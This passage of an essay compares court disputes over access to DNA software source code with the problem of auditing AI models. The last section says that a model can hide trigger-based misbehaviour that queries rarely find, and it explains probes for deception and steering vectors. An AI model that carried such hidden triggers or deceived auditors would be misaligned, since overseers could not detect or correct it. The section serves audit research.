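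A simpler argument was that the defence needed the code to prepare its questions for Perlin. This is more persuasive because it doesn't require treating a program as a person. But the judges found that Wakefield's lawyers had not properly raised it at trial, and that it would have failed anyway without a motion showing need. Wakefield's lawyer then asked the US Supreme Court, in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Hug, 2022), to decide whether the right to confront witnesses requires disclosure of the code. The Third Circuit was still citing the New York ruling with approval in 2026.

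Judge Rivera agreed that Wakefield's conviction should stand because the other evidence was overwhelming, but she thought it was an error to admit the TrueAllele results. She compared Cybergenetics to a student who writes the right equation and an answer without showing the working. A teacher can check the student's answer, but nobody knows the correct likelihood ratio. She also noted Perlin's testimony that his team had "made no effort to preserve" earlier versions of TrueAllele, which could leave a defendant with a right to inspect code that no longer exists. She suggested that a judge in a later case could order access under a protective order. New York Appellate Digest (2022) describes that question as still open.

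In September 2024, Maryland's intermediate appeal court upheld a TrueAllele result in the case of Tyrone Harvin, who was convicted of raping and murdering an 83-year-old woman. According to Ripken's opinion in *Tyrone Harvin v. State of Maryland*, his lawyers conceded at oral argument that they were challenging how the police analyst had used the program, not the program itself. For one swab, TrueAllele gave no usable result when the analyst told it to assume two contributors, but matched Harvin with a ratio of at least 39 trillion when she told it to assume one. The judges left it to the defence to challenge that choice in cross-examination. The case is evidence of how much TrueAllele's results depend on its settings, but the court did not rule on source code.

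### What Anderson's lawyers received

Hunter Anderson's lawyers challenged TrueAllele itself, calling Nathaniel Adams, the defence expert in Pickett and Caneiro, and Jeanna Matthews, a computer scientist who had studied FST with him. At a two-day hearing, both said that the program could not be considered reliable under established software engineering principles. Brann (2023) admitted the evidence anyway in *United States v. Anderson*. Anderson pleaded guilty to possessing the gun, which police had found in a bag with his ID, but kept the right to appeal the DNA ruling. He received a 78-month sentence.

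TrueAllele's likelihood ratio for Anderson was 11.5 trillion. On appeal, Bove put great weight on how much the prosecution had already disclosed:

- the algorithm that guides TrueAllele's calculations
- the use of a computer running TrueAllele, with the DNA profiles from the gun and from Anderson
- about 27,000 other DNA profiles from a university research laboratory
- records of tests on the two main parts of the program, one of which separates mixtures into individual profiles while the other calculates the ratios
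- a log of changes to the source code, including bug fixes
- the results that five other programs gave for the same gun

This went well beyond what Cybergenetics had offered in Chubbs, where the defence could only submit a limited set of test data and see the results. It also included some of the records that Pickett's lawyers had wanted along with the code. A reviewer can use a log of bug fixes to see where the program has gone wrong before, then try similar inputs on a working copy.

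Perlin was the prosecution's only witness at the hearing, so most of the figures in the opinion are the company's own. He presented 42 validation studies. Eight were peer-reviewed, and he had helped write seven of those. The judges in Pickett had counted 36 studies, seven of them peer-reviewed, so the published evidence had barely grown. Perlin also testified that about 400 organisations and more than 250 criminal defence teams had used TrueAllele, and that courts had ruled it admissible in 37 US cases.

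### Why the court did not require the code

To separate science from an expert's bare opinion, a judge applying Daubert asks whether the method can be tested. Bove concluded that anyone with a working copy of TrueAllele can test it by feeding it DNA mixtures of known composition. The program has made an error if it implicates someone who did not contribute to the mixture or misses someone who did. The defence had the means to run such tests, so the method was testable whether or not anyone could read the code.

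The opinion describes source code as words and programmer's syntax that put the algorithm into practice, and points out that the defence already had the algorithm. But Anderson's experts doubted that the code followed the algorithm correctly, and they could not check that from the algorithm alone. Bove also suggested comparing TrueAllele's change log with the readily accessible source code of the other programs. That comparison would show how other programmers had solved the same problems, but not whether Cybergenetics had solved them correctly. The better answer to the experts is that a serious departure from the algorithm should affect the results, so a test might reveal it.

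Testability is also a weak requirement, because a program can be testable and still fail every test. Third Circuit precedent does not require that anyone has tested the method, so the finding of reliability depended mainly on the test results and on acceptance among forensic scientists.

Bove's remark that Daubert is "not a criminal discovery device" means that a defendant cannot have reliable evidence excluded just because they want more material. Bove pointed to prosecutors' disclosure duties and to a judge's power to exclude an expert who stonewalls under cross-examination.

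Neither is sure to help a defendant who wants code that only Cybergenetics holds. Anderson could have tried to subpoena the company, as Ellis had done in the same state. The court did not say whether a subpoena would have worked.

### Six errors per thousand lines

One defence expert testified that software contains an average of six errors per thousand lines of code. Pickett's judges heard that TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines. If the version used in Anderson's case was the same length and of average quality, it would contain

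170 × 6 = 1,020 errors

Bove found this insufficient because the defence had not connected the average to TrueAllele, let alone to Anderson's result. Perlin accepted that an error could hypothetically affect a likelihood ratio, but said that extensive testing had revealed no error that did. One of Anderson's experts had reviewed the TrueAllele code in Ellis. The expert did not point to any fault found there, and Anderson's lawyers did not ask for relief from the Ellis protective order to present one.

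Bove was right that the number proves little by itself. Perlin testified in Wakefield that the 170,000 lines include the user interface and the code that communicates with databases. An error in those parts might freeze a screen without changing any ratio. If only one error in a hundred affected the calculation, there would be about ten such errors, and some of those might make a negligible difference or favour the defendant. Likewise, of the thousands of errors alleged in the Alcotest's code, the court found only one that could put a wrong result on a driver's report.

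But that one error came to light because an expert read the code. A court that refuses access to the code but requires a defendant to link an error to the result may be asking for something the defendant cannot provide. Anderson was better placed than most defendants, because his lawyers had an expert who had seen the code and a computer on which to run the program. The opinion mentions no defence test that produced a suspicious ratio. His case is therefore a poor guide to what a court should do when a defendant has neither such an expert nor such a computer.

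### What testing can miss

Testing a program on known mixtures is a good way to find out whether it often misses real contributors or implicates strangers, but it is much worse at exposing a fault that occurs only in unusual samples, such as the STRmix fault that came to light in Queensland. When laboratories in South Australia and New Zealand checked more than 20,000 cases for that fault, they found it in 22, or about one in 900. A validation study of 100 similar samples would have had only about a 10 percent chance of including an affected one. Raising that chance to 95 percent would have taken about 2,700 samples, and the tester would still have had to notice that the answer was wrong.

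The 27,000 profiles offered to Anderson's lawyers would not have solved this problem, because comparing them all with the DNA from the gun gives 27,000 results from a single mixture. Such a test could show whether TrueAllele tended to implicate strangers in that mixture, which is more relevant than an average from other cases. If none of the 27,000 scored above one, the defence could be 95 percent confident that the true rate of implicating strangers in that mixture was below about one in 9,000.

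The same test would probably miss an inflated ratio. Suppose the correct ratio for Anderson was one million and a fault had raised it to 11.5 trillion. No more than one stranger in a million should have a correct ratio of a million or higher, so the 27,000 profiles would very likely include nobody who matched as well as Anderson did. A jury might treat both numbers as overwhelming, so this fault might not have changed a verdict. It would matter far more in a case where the correct ratio was close to one.

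PCAST, a group of White House science advisers, wanted both kinds of check in the 2016 report that the Pickett judges relied on. It called DNA software "a major improvement over purely subjective interpretation" but said the programs still needed careful scrutiny, including checks on whether they correctly implement their methods. Rivera quoted both the praise and the warning, while Sutton quoted only the praise.

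PCAST also thought that the published evidence covered only mixtures of up to three people in which the person of interest supplied at least 20 percent of the DNA. Gissantaner's alleged share was 7 percent. Sutton relied on tests by the FBI, the Michigan State Police and 31 laboratories whose results appeared in a joint article. The tests included mixtures with smaller shares and smaller amounts of DNA than the one on the pistol. They are a reasonable answer to the concern about range, since laboratories can extend the evidence by testing more samples, but they do not answer the concern about implementation.

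### Six programs with similar answers

Cybergenetics ran the DNA profiles from Anderson and the gun through five programs made by others, and Bove reported that each gave a ratio similar to TrueAllele's. This is stronger evidence than the 42 validation studies in one respect, because it concerns the sample in the case. Programs with separate code are unlikely to contain the same mistake, so if a mistake in TrueAllele had greatly changed its ratio, that ratio should have differed clearly from the other five.

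However, the six answers were not independent. All the programs used peak data from the same laboratory, and the company with the most to gain from agreement ran them all. If the company also used the same wrong assumption in every program, all the answers would be wrong.

A wrong allele frequency is one way this could happen. In the earlier one-locus example, the suspect has alleles a and b, the sample shows only a, and the probability of drop-out is 0.5. With a frequency of 0.1 for allele a, the likelihood ratio is 4.8. If someone enters 0.05 by mistake, every correctly written program of this type will report 9.8. With the same mistake at ten such loci, their combined ratio would be about 1,300 times too high. Reading the source code would not reveal the mistake either, because it is in the data.

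The opinion does not state how close the six ratios were or which settings the company used. In the study of Portuguese casework, a single change of settings moved a few ratios more than 10,000-fold. Anderson's lawyers had received the results, so an expert could have rerun at least some of the programs with different settings. A comparison by someone outside Cybergenetics would have been more convincing, whichever side it helped.

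### Error rates from other samples

The court also relied on TrueAllele's low rate of false positives, which are results that wrongly suggest someone contributed to a sample. The rate, 0.005 percent or one in 20,000, comes from a 2014 study that Perlin conducted with Virginia's forensic science department, using samples from 72 criminal cases. Perlin estimated that people who interpret DNA by hand make such errors 2 to 6 percent of the time. For a ratio as high as Anderson's, he put TrueAllele's error rate at about one in 146 trillion.

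According to Bove, Perlin based the estimate of 146 trillion on the strength of the likelihood ratio, as nobody has compared that many people with a DNA sample. Coble's rule from the Caneiro hearing supports the estimate, since it implies that no more than one stranger in 11.5 trillion should score as high as Anderson did, and Perlin's figure is within that limit. But the rule assumes that the program calculated the ratio correctly, which the defence disputed. A fault that inflated the ratio would also have made the estimated error rate too low.

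The 0.005 percent rate measured in the Virginia study may not apply to a new sample, because the rate depends on how many people contributed DNA, how much they left and whether the analyst entered the right number of contributors. In the FBI's tests of STRmix, the rate rose from 0.1 to 1.7 percent when analysts assumed one contributor too many. The study cited in Gissantaner found that STRmix gave about 1 percent of non-contributors a ratio favouring inclusion. That is 200 times the rate in the Virginia study, but the studies used different samples, so it doesn't show that TrueAllele is 200 times better. A court that wants an error rate for the DNA on a particular gun needs tests on similar mixtures.

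Anderson argued that the rate also ignored mistakes by the program's operators, who choose the number of contributors and how many times to repeat the analysis. Bove replied that the court had already accepted fingerprint examination, which involves more personal judgment, and that the defence could have found such mistakes by testing. Such testing was realistic in Anderson's case because his lawyers could use the program and change its settings themselves.

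In the 2021 draft of its review of DNA mixture methods, NIST wrote that the field lacked "established and accepted criteria" for complex mixtures with little DNA. The Ninth Circuit cited that concern in *United States v. Russell* (2024), when it ruled that admitting a STRmix result without a Daubert hearing was not a harmless error. NIST removed the passage from the final version in December 2024 but kept its conclusion that too little data was publicly available for an external and independent assessment of the software.

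Bove held that federal law does not require such an assessment, and that peer review and general acceptance were enough. That may be legally correct, but NIST's conclusion weakens the factual case for relying on tests instead of code. Outsiders who judge a program by its test results need to see those results in detail, including the samples and settings used. Publishing the test data would reveal much less of a company's technology than publishing its code.

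### Johnston: exclusion for other reasons

In March 2025, a federal judge in the Eastern District of New York excluded DNA results in an assault case without finding fault with any source code. The DNA came from a comforter that six biological relatives had used. According to Hausman, Pollock and colleagues in *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston*, the judge found the results unreliable because of gaps in what the laboratory could do and because the government had not given it necessary facts. The judge also considered the results irrelevant, because nobody disputed that the defendant's and alleged victim's DNA was on their own comforter, and thought the evidence could unfairly influence the jury.

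That summary comes from lawyers who support Johnston, but the problem they describe is real. The analyst chooses the two explanations that a likelihood ratio compares, and the second is usually that an unrelated stranger left the DNA. When the sample comes from a family's bedding, a relative is a more plausible alternative. In *Brief of Amici Curiae The Legal Aid Society*, filed on 1 December 2025, Hausman, Pollock and colleagues cited a NIST report which warns that relatives of a real contributor can also get high ratios.

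The effect is easiest to see with DNA from one person. Suppose that person and the suspect both have alleles a and b at a locus, each with a population frequency of 0.1, and that no alleles drop out. An unrelated person would have the same pair with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02. A sibling of the suspect would have it with probability (1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.02) / 4 = 0.305, because siblings often inherit the same alleles.

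| Alternative source of the DNA | Likelihood ratio at one locus | Likelihood ratio over ten such loci |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated person | 50 | about 98 quadrillion |
| A brother or sister of the suspect | 3.3 | about 144,000 |

Even if a program calculated both rows correctly, choosing the wrong alternative would make the evidence look hundreds of billions of times stronger than it is. Neither a code review nor an ordinary validation study would reveal the mistake.

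The ratio also cannot show how the DNA got there. People leave DNA on things they use every day, so Johnston's would be expected on his own bedding whether or not an assault had taken place. The government appealed to the Second Circuit, where the Legal Aid Society and two associations of defence lawyers filed a brief asking the court to uphold the exclusion. A ruling either way would mostly concern how laboratories frame their questions about DNA, and would not settle whether defendants may see source code.

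### How the rulings divide

The main appeal rulings on DNA software favour prosecutors, but they do not all address the code:

| Position on the source code | Appeal rulings |
|---|---|
| The evidence could be admitted, or the company could keep its secret, without disclosure | Foley (Pennsylvania, 2012), Chubbs (California, 2015), Simmer (Nebraska, 2019), Wakefield (New York, 2022), Anderson (Third Circuit, 2026) |
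| The defence was entitled to inspect the code | Pickett (New Jersey, 2021) |
| The court did not have to decide | Gissantaner (Sixth Circuit, 2021), Harvin (Maryland, 2024) |

Courts have rejected access less firmly than the count of five to one suggests. In Chubbs, an unpublished decision, the court denied access mainly because an expert had not explained why he needed the code. The Wakefield decision depended partly on an old statute and on a motion that the defense had not made. Anderson is the most fully reasoned of the five decisions, but the defendant's lawyers had received a great deal of other material. Trial judges in Johnson and Ellis and a trial court in Fairfax County, Virginia, ordered access to the code of FST or TrueAllele.

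Courts have more clearly favoured the prosecution on whether juries may hear the results. The courts in Foley, Simmer, Gissantaner, Wakefield, Harvin and Anderson all ruled for admission. In *United States v. Jones* (2020), the Second Circuit also accepted results from FST, after New York City had stopped using it. The laboratory had dropped the program because it did not meet the requirements of the FBI's national DNA database, according to *Second Circuit OKs Use of Now-Defunct DNA Testing Method*, an account of the case by the law firm Patterson Belknap.

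On the other side, the appeal courts in *Williams* and *Russell* objected to trial judges admitting software results without first holding a reliability hearing. Two federal trial judges excluded results altogether, in *Johnston* and in *Ortiz*, the California case in which the sample probably had too many contributors. Criminal Legal News credits the *Ortiz* ruling to a defence expert, Dan Krane. Both defendants succeeded by showing that the software's answer did not suit the sample or the question in their case, and neither exclusion depended on access to source code.

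Before the Third Circuit upheld Brann's 2023 ruling, judges in two Hawaii cases, one in New York and one in Louisiana had already relied on it when they considered TrueAllele, according to Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*. The Pickett judges had warned that a long line of citations can rest on very little evidence. That criticism is weaker here than it was against Foley, because Brann heard two days of testimony from experts on both sides, but most of the evidence for TrueAllele still came from its creator.

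## Public laboratory or private firm: who can be made to disclose

Hunter Anderson wanted source code that belonged to a private company, and neither the police nor the prosecutors had a copy. Defendants facing results from FST or STRmix were in a different position, because public bodies developed both programs.

Employees of New York City's medical examiner invented FST and had consultants program it, according to ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*. The laboratory used it in about 1,350 criminal cases and tested samples for about 50 other jurisdictions. STRmix comes from ESR in New Zealand and Forensic Science South Australia, which license it to laboratories worldwide.

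| | FST | STRmix | TrueAllele | Commercial AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | New York City's medical examiner | Public bodies in New Zealand and South Australia | A private firm in Pittsburgh | A private firm |
| Who runs it | The medical examiner's laboratory | Licensed laboratories, including 44 in the US by April 2019 | Cybergenetics and about ten licensed laboratories | Usually the developer, with customers connecting over the internet |
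| Who holds the source code or weights | The city | The developers | Cybergenetics | The developer, unless it publishes them |
| Response to defence requests for code | Refusal until a court order in 2016 | Access for defence experts on request | Refusal, or inspection on strict terms | No settled practice |

An AI developer most resembles Cybergenetics but depends even more on secrecy. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that copyright requires a human author. Programmers wrote TrueAllele's code, whereas a mathematical training process produces model weights. Patents cover only inventions specific enough to define in an application, and much progress in AI comes from better data and accumulated know-how. Trade-secret law is therefore often the only legal protection for weights.

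### What the prosecution already holds

Rule 16 and the constitutional duty to disclose favourable evidence under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) extend only to the prosecution team, which includes the police who worked on the case.

Both duties fit FST best because the laboratory that tested the evidence also owned the code. The fit was still imperfect in *Johnson*, the case that led to the disclosure of FST's code, because it was a federal prosecution and federal prosecutors do not control a city laboratory.

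Licensed software mostly falls outside both duties. Virginia's forensic laboratory had reported TrueAllele results in more than 800 criminal cases by the time Clark Watson, a defendant in Fairfax County, sought the source code. TrueAllele's developer, Cybergenetics, told the court that the laboratory had only the executable program, which people cannot readily read, and so the state had no source code to hand over.

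A defendant can still use these disclosure duties to get a laboratory's own validation data, settings and run records, but they do not help with a fault that nobody has noticed. Anderson might have argued that Cybergenetics joined the prosecution team when it analysed the evidence for the police, but Bove's account of the duties does not settle whether it did. Police who used a commercial AI model over the internet would hold even less than Virginia's laboratory did, perhaps only their questions and the model's answers.

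### Subpoenas and borders

A subpoena can reach people outside the prosecution team. Under *Nixon*, the party requesting the items must show that they are relevant, admissible and specifically identified, that it cannot reasonably get them another way, and that it cannot prepare properly for trial without them. The request also cannot be a "fishing expedition", the phrase Bove later used about Anderson's demand for the code. A judge can cancel or narrow a subpoena if compliance would be unreasonable or oppressive.

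Federal judges have nonetheless found that defendants could meet the Rule 17 standard for both public laboratories and private firms. According to ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*, Judge Caproni decided in *Johnson* that the code for FST, a public laboratory's program, was relevant and would be admissible at least at a Daubert hearing. A judge who thinks Rule 17 covers only trials would reject that reasoning. In *Ellis*, Judge Ambrose let a subpoena to Cybergenetics, a private firm, stand with much less explanation. The New York City Bar Association (2022) asked the rules committee to loosen Rule 17, as the pending amendment would do.

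Location also affects who can be made to disclose source code. A lawyer in a federal case can serve a subpoena anywhere in the United States, but a state court's subpoena normally has no force outside the state. Under a uniform law that the states have adopted, the trial judge certifies that an out-of-state witness is needed, and a judge in the witness's state decides whether to order compliance. A defendant in Virginia who wants source code from a firm in Pittsburgh may therefore have to persuade two judges.

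Watson's case shows how this can go wrong. The Fairfax court issued its certificate on 23 August 2019, but Cybergenetics says nobody served it with a subpoena. Three weeks later, a prosecutor contacted the company and emailed it an unsigned copy of the defence's motion. The company responded with the materials it had available. In August 2020 the court held a hearing on whether to exclude the DNA evidence. Cybergenetics had no lawyer at the hearing, and the court then ordered it to produce the code. If the company's account is right, Watson might have had trouble enforcing that order in Pennsylvania.

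STRmix's developers are in New Zealand and Australia, which makes them even harder to compel. Federal law allows a US court to subpoena someone abroad only if that person is a US national or resident, so a defendant would ordinarily need help from a court in one of those countries. Most leading AI developers are American companies that a federal court can easily subpoena, but an auditor cannot obtain a subpoena without a court case.

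### Public-records laws and purchasing contracts

Freedom-of-information laws let people request a government body's records whether or not they face a criminal charge, so auditors as well as defendants could use them. The federal act covers records that an agency controls and does not apply to private companies. It exempts trade secrets and confidential business information that the agency got from outside the government. A public laboratory that has only an executable program has no source code to release. If it had a copy of the source code, the exemption would probably cover it.

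A requester would have had a better argument for obtaining FST's code. New York's public-records law exempts trade secrets if disclosure would substantially injure the competitive position of "the subject enterprise". That phrase describes a company much better than a city laboratory that was the only user of its own program. But the code became public through Caproni's order, not a records request.

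New Zealand's law also protects trade secrets, unless the public interest in disclosure outweighs the harm. Those who can request information under it are mainly citizens, residents and people in the country, so a defendant in New Jersey could not easily use it.

A government buyer can also negotiate for access before it signs a contract. It could require the seller to let defence experts inspect the code on fixed terms, or to deposit the code with an independent custodian. Perlin, in *Declaration of Mark W. Perlin*, stated that more than 12 crime laboratories had bought TrueAllele. Any of them could have asked for such terms, but they had little reason to, because a crime laboratory wants a program that works and gains nothing directly when a defence expert inspects it. A legislature would probably have to make access a standard condition of purchase.

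Governments have less bargaining power over large AI developers than over makers of DNA software. Crime laboratories are a large part of the market for DNA software, but a company that sells a general-purpose model to millions of people can afford to lose one agency's business.

### Excluding the evidence

A judge can exclude a program's results without having power over its owner, so exclusion works equally well against a city laboratory, a firm in another state or an institute in New Zealand. The trial judge in Chubbs used this remedy, although the appeal court reversed the decision. Judges have also excluded results because they doubted the science. Trial courts in Maryland and Louisiana have excluded TrueAllele evidence after Daubert challenges, according to Murphy's *Give Me Liberty or Give Me the Source Code* (2024).

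A few rulings excluding a program's results may not persuade its owner to disclose the code. Judge Mark Dwyer of Brooklyn excluded FST results in two cases in 2014, but almost every other judge admitted them. The city kept withholding the code until Caproni's order two years later.

The city had more than a thousand past cases to defend, which gave it a reason to avoid scrutiny unrelated to trade secrets. It had no licence fees to lose if someone copied FST. Public ownership made the code legally easier to obtain, but it did not make the laboratory more willing to share it.

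Courts can put pressure on Cybergenetics by excluding its results, because the company sells them for use in court. That pressure is now weaker in the federal courts bound by Anderson. Excluding a model's output would have little effect on most AI developers, since few of their customers buy it as evidence.

### STRmix's access policy

STRmix's owners open their code to defence experts as a matter of policy. That policy helped prosecutors in *District of Columbia v. James Brandon*, in which the defendant asked the court to make them provide the code. Judge Robert Salerno refused in 2019. The owners announced the decision in PR Newswire's *DC Court Rules STRmix Source Code Inspection Is Available, But Unnecessary* (2019). They quoted Salerno as writing that STRmix "is not a secret product" because defence experts could ask the owners for:

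- the source code
- a trial version of the software
- the developers' validation records
- the user's manual

Salerno also found that Brandon had not explained why anyone needed the code to judge the program's reliability when the developers and the local laboratory had done validation studies. The judge did not decide whether a court could compel the government to provide the code.

The trial version may be the most useful item on the list, since an expert can use it to test ideas from reading the code. The policy has not always worked well, as Adams's review in Caneiro showed. The owners set the terms and can change them. The policy also covers only experts in prosecutions that use STRmix evidence, so it would not help a researcher who wanted to audit the program outside a case.

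### The dispute over a trade-secret privilege

Even if a disclosure rule covers the code, the owner can still claim trade-secret privilege. Rebecca Wexler, a law professor, argued in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) that courts should not recognise this privilege in criminal cases. She found little historical basis for it, and thought Chubbs was probably the first US appeal ruling to uphold it in a criminal prosecution. Trade-secret law exists mainly to stop rivals from taking a business's secrets unfairly, and a defendant who wants to test the evidence is not a rival. A protective order can prevent leaks while the defence examines the code, whereas the privilege can keep relevant evidence from the defendant altogether.

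In his declaration for Cybergenetics, Perlin said the company had invested millions of dollars over two decades. He argued that an expert who has read the code could sell it or use what they learned in another program, and that a court would typically order that expert to pay only legal fees. Prosecutors add that firms will invent fewer forensic tools if using them in court puts their secrets at risk, which would also hurt innocent suspects.

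The risk grows with the number of inspections, which is a good reply to Wexler. Cybergenetics had used TrueAllele in more than 1,000 criminal cases. If an expert inspected the code in each of 1,000 cases, and each inspection had a one in 1,000 chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak would be

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

A judge can also lift a protective order later, as Caproni did for FST after about 15 months.

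The company's argument has weaknesses too. Perlin listed five lawsuits in which protective orders had failed, but all were civil and at least three did not involve source code. Of those three, *Apple v. Samsung* concerned the terms of a patent licence, and the other two concerned a drug maker's and a tyre maker's documents. STRmix is a more relevant comparison. Its owners were already offering code to defence experts in April 2019, when 44 US laboratories used the program. By November 2024, 89 laboratory systems used it. The two counts may not be exactly comparable, and the policy may not have caused the growth, but confidential inspection did not ruin the product.

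Secrecy also makes outsiders depend on the company to report its own problems. Perlin disclosed that until February 2014, TrueAllele's method of calculating the final ratio could understate it about tenfold, which would usually have favoured defendants. Outsiders would find it just as hard to detect a change that favoured prosecutors.

On balance, Wexler's position is more convincing, because courts can reduce the risk of leaks without denying access to everyone. They could, for example, let one thorough review serve several cases, so that fewer people would see the code and experts like Adams would not have to start again each time.

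### The Justice in Forensic Algorithms bill

Congress could abolish the trade-secret privilege for forensic software, as Representatives Mark Takano and Dwight Evans have proposed more than once. In *Reps. Takano and Evans Reintroduce the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act* (2021), Takano's office argued that a developer's trade secrets should never outweigh a defendant's right to due process.

The latest known version of the bill, the *Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act of 2024*, would stop owners from using trade-secret privilege to deny the defence access to evidence. It would also give NIST a year to set up a programme of testing standards for forensic software, including checks for whether the software affects racial and economic groups differently. The testing programme is closer to an independent audit than the limit on privilege is, because it would not depend on a defendant's request.

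The bill went to two House committees on 15 February 2024, did not advance, and lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Its sponsors do not appear to have reintroduced it. Idaho has gone further with a different kind of software, pretrial risk assessment tools, which predict whether a defendant will miss court or reoffend. Since 2019, state law has barred builders and users of these tools from citing trade secrets to block discovery of how they were built and validated.

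### Regulators and the Takings Clause

A legislature can also order companies to disclose information when there is no court case. A company may argue that such a law takes its property. The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property.

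Monsanto had submitted research data to the Environmental Protection Agency to register its pesticides. A later law let the agency publish some of this data and use it when assessing rivals' products. The Court decided that this could be a taking of data submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the statute promised confidentiality. It was not a taking of data submitted after the law changed in 1978, because Monsanto then knew the terms and chose to apply anyway. The Court did not block the law even for the earlier data, because Monsanto could seek compensation through arbitration and then in court.

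Musser knows of only one case in which a court has struck down a whole statute as a taking of trade secrets. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit rejected a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies reveal their ingredients. One judge in the majority thought that publishing a secret destroys the whole property right. The other weighed the economic loss, the company's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action.

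Elon Musk's AI company xAI has used both lines of argument against California's AB 2013. Since January 2026 the law has required developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources of the datasets, their approximate size and whether they contain copyrighted material. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company argued that publication would destroy its secrets and that California offered no compensation. xAI had begun investing in its data in early 2023, about a year before legislators introduced the bill.

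Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), xAI had described the AI industry in general terms without identifying its own secrets. It argued that differences between companies' datasets were valuable, but did not allege that its own were unique or unusually large. The defendant in Chubbs also lost because of vagueness, since his expert did not explain specifically enough why he needed a secret. xAI could remedy its own vagueness by giving the court details under seal.

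xAI came closer with its claim that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech, which the Constitution protects less strongly, because they help customers choose between products. The order, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes at length, found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point. To block the law before trial, it had to show that it was likely to win.

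The company appealed, and on 18 November it asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse Bernal's decision. The court had not ruled by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The law remains in force. The Ninth Circuit might uphold only part of it. In a November ruling on California's climate disclosure laws, the court let the state require companies to report direct emissions but temporarily blocked requirements on indirect emissions and financial risk (*9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, Law360).

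A law that let auditors inspect a model in confidence would be easier to defend than one that required publication, because the developer would keep its secret. But xAI also cited *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by giving union organisers access to their land. A developer could compare an auditor's access to its weights with the organisers' access. The Court treated inspections differently when a government requires them in return for a permit or similar benefit, and cited Monsanto as an example. Auditors' access would therefore be easier to defend as a condition of a licence to operate a model than as a duty on every developer.

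Musser recommends that legislators specify in advance which submissions the government may make public and set up an arbitration process for companies that want compensation. If a court then found that an inspection had taken one developer's trade secret, it could award that developer money and leave the law in place for everyone else.

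## What source code shows, and what model weights, training data and logs show

A law that let auditors inspect an AI model in confidence would still have to specify what they may see. For DNA software, the main thing to inspect was the source code, because the makers of a genotyping program publish its method and a reviewer can check the code against that method line by line. This check can expose a missing factor of 2 or an undisclosed addition, such as FST's rule for dropping loci.

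A large language model, the kind of AI model behind chatbots, also has code, but the code is short and differs little from one model to the next. It turns text into numbers, multiplies them by the weights in one layer after another, and converts the result into a probability for each possible next word. The difference between an honest model and a deceptive one lies almost entirely in the weights. Two of the experiments below used Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model with about 70 billion weights, which would take a person about 2,200 years to read at one weight per second without stopping.

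Reading a model's weights would settle very little, because no single weight has a correct value. Each layer contains many small calculating units that work side by side. A developer could shuffle their order, moving each unit's weights along with it, and the model would give exactly the same answers. A layer of 1,000 units has 1,000 × 999 × … × 1 possible orders, a number with 2,568 digits. Two models can therefore behave identically even though their lists of weights look completely different.

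Developers also have no full specification to check a model against. They can write down principles for its behaviour, but not a formula that gives the right response to every request. The verification that Adams wanted for TrueAllele therefore cannot be done for a language model as a whole. An auditor has to run experiments on the model instead, and the auditor's level of access determines which experiments are possible.

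Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that a rigorous audit requires more than querying the model. They said it also needs white-box access, including to the model's weights and internal calculations, and information about how the developer built and tested the model. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) calls their case strong but notes that they gave no concrete technique for such an audit. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 tested how much the extra access helps.

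### What each kind of access lets an auditor do

An auditor who can only query a model chooses inputs and reads the answers, as technicians did when they gave the Alcotest known samples. This is often the quickest way to notice a fault in everyday use, such as a tendency to agree with users who are wrong. Someone who studied only the weights or the training data might never think to look for it. But queries work badly when a fault depends on a trigger. If a model misbehaves only when the input contains a particular string of eight letters, there are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, strings to try. At a million a day, trying them all would take more than 570 years.

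Some interfaces also return output probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each possible next word. These can reveal a bias that doesn't appear in the answers. Suppose a model that screens loan applications gives "approve" a probability of 0.70 for one name and 0.55 for another on otherwise identical forms. An auditor who can see the probabilities needs only one query per name to find the gap. If the auditor sees only the answers and the system always outputs the likelier word, both applicants get "approve" and the gap goes unnoticed, although the same bias could lead to the rejection of a weaker application. If the system instead picks words at random according to their probabilities, the auditor would need about 160 answers per name for an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap.

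It can be hard to let an auditor query a model without also revealing some of its internals. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), researchers planted flaws in medical prediction models and had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra look for them. The AI auditor could submit any inputs and get back exact log-odds (a way of expressing probability), but could not see the weights. The researchers also had to remove internal details from the tool's error messages, because those details could have helped an auditor learn about the flaw.

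Activations are the intermediate numbers a model calculates as it processes an input. Gradients measure how much the result would change if a weight or an activation changed slightly, so an auditor can use them to search for a harmful input step by step instead of guessing. With activations, an auditor can build a probe, a simple formula that combines them into a score for something like deception. The auditor can also alter activations with a steering vector. To make one, the auditor runs the model on pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as an honest and a dishonest reply, and subtracts one set of activations from the other. Adding this vector to the activations while the model answers a new question shows how that difference affects the answer.

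*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* used this method to test for bias and often found substantial bias where ordinary input-output tests showed little. A second input-output test, which altered the inputs differently, confirmed that the bias was real. An auditor could therefore have found it with queries alone by choosing the right test, but access to the activations removed the need to guess which one.

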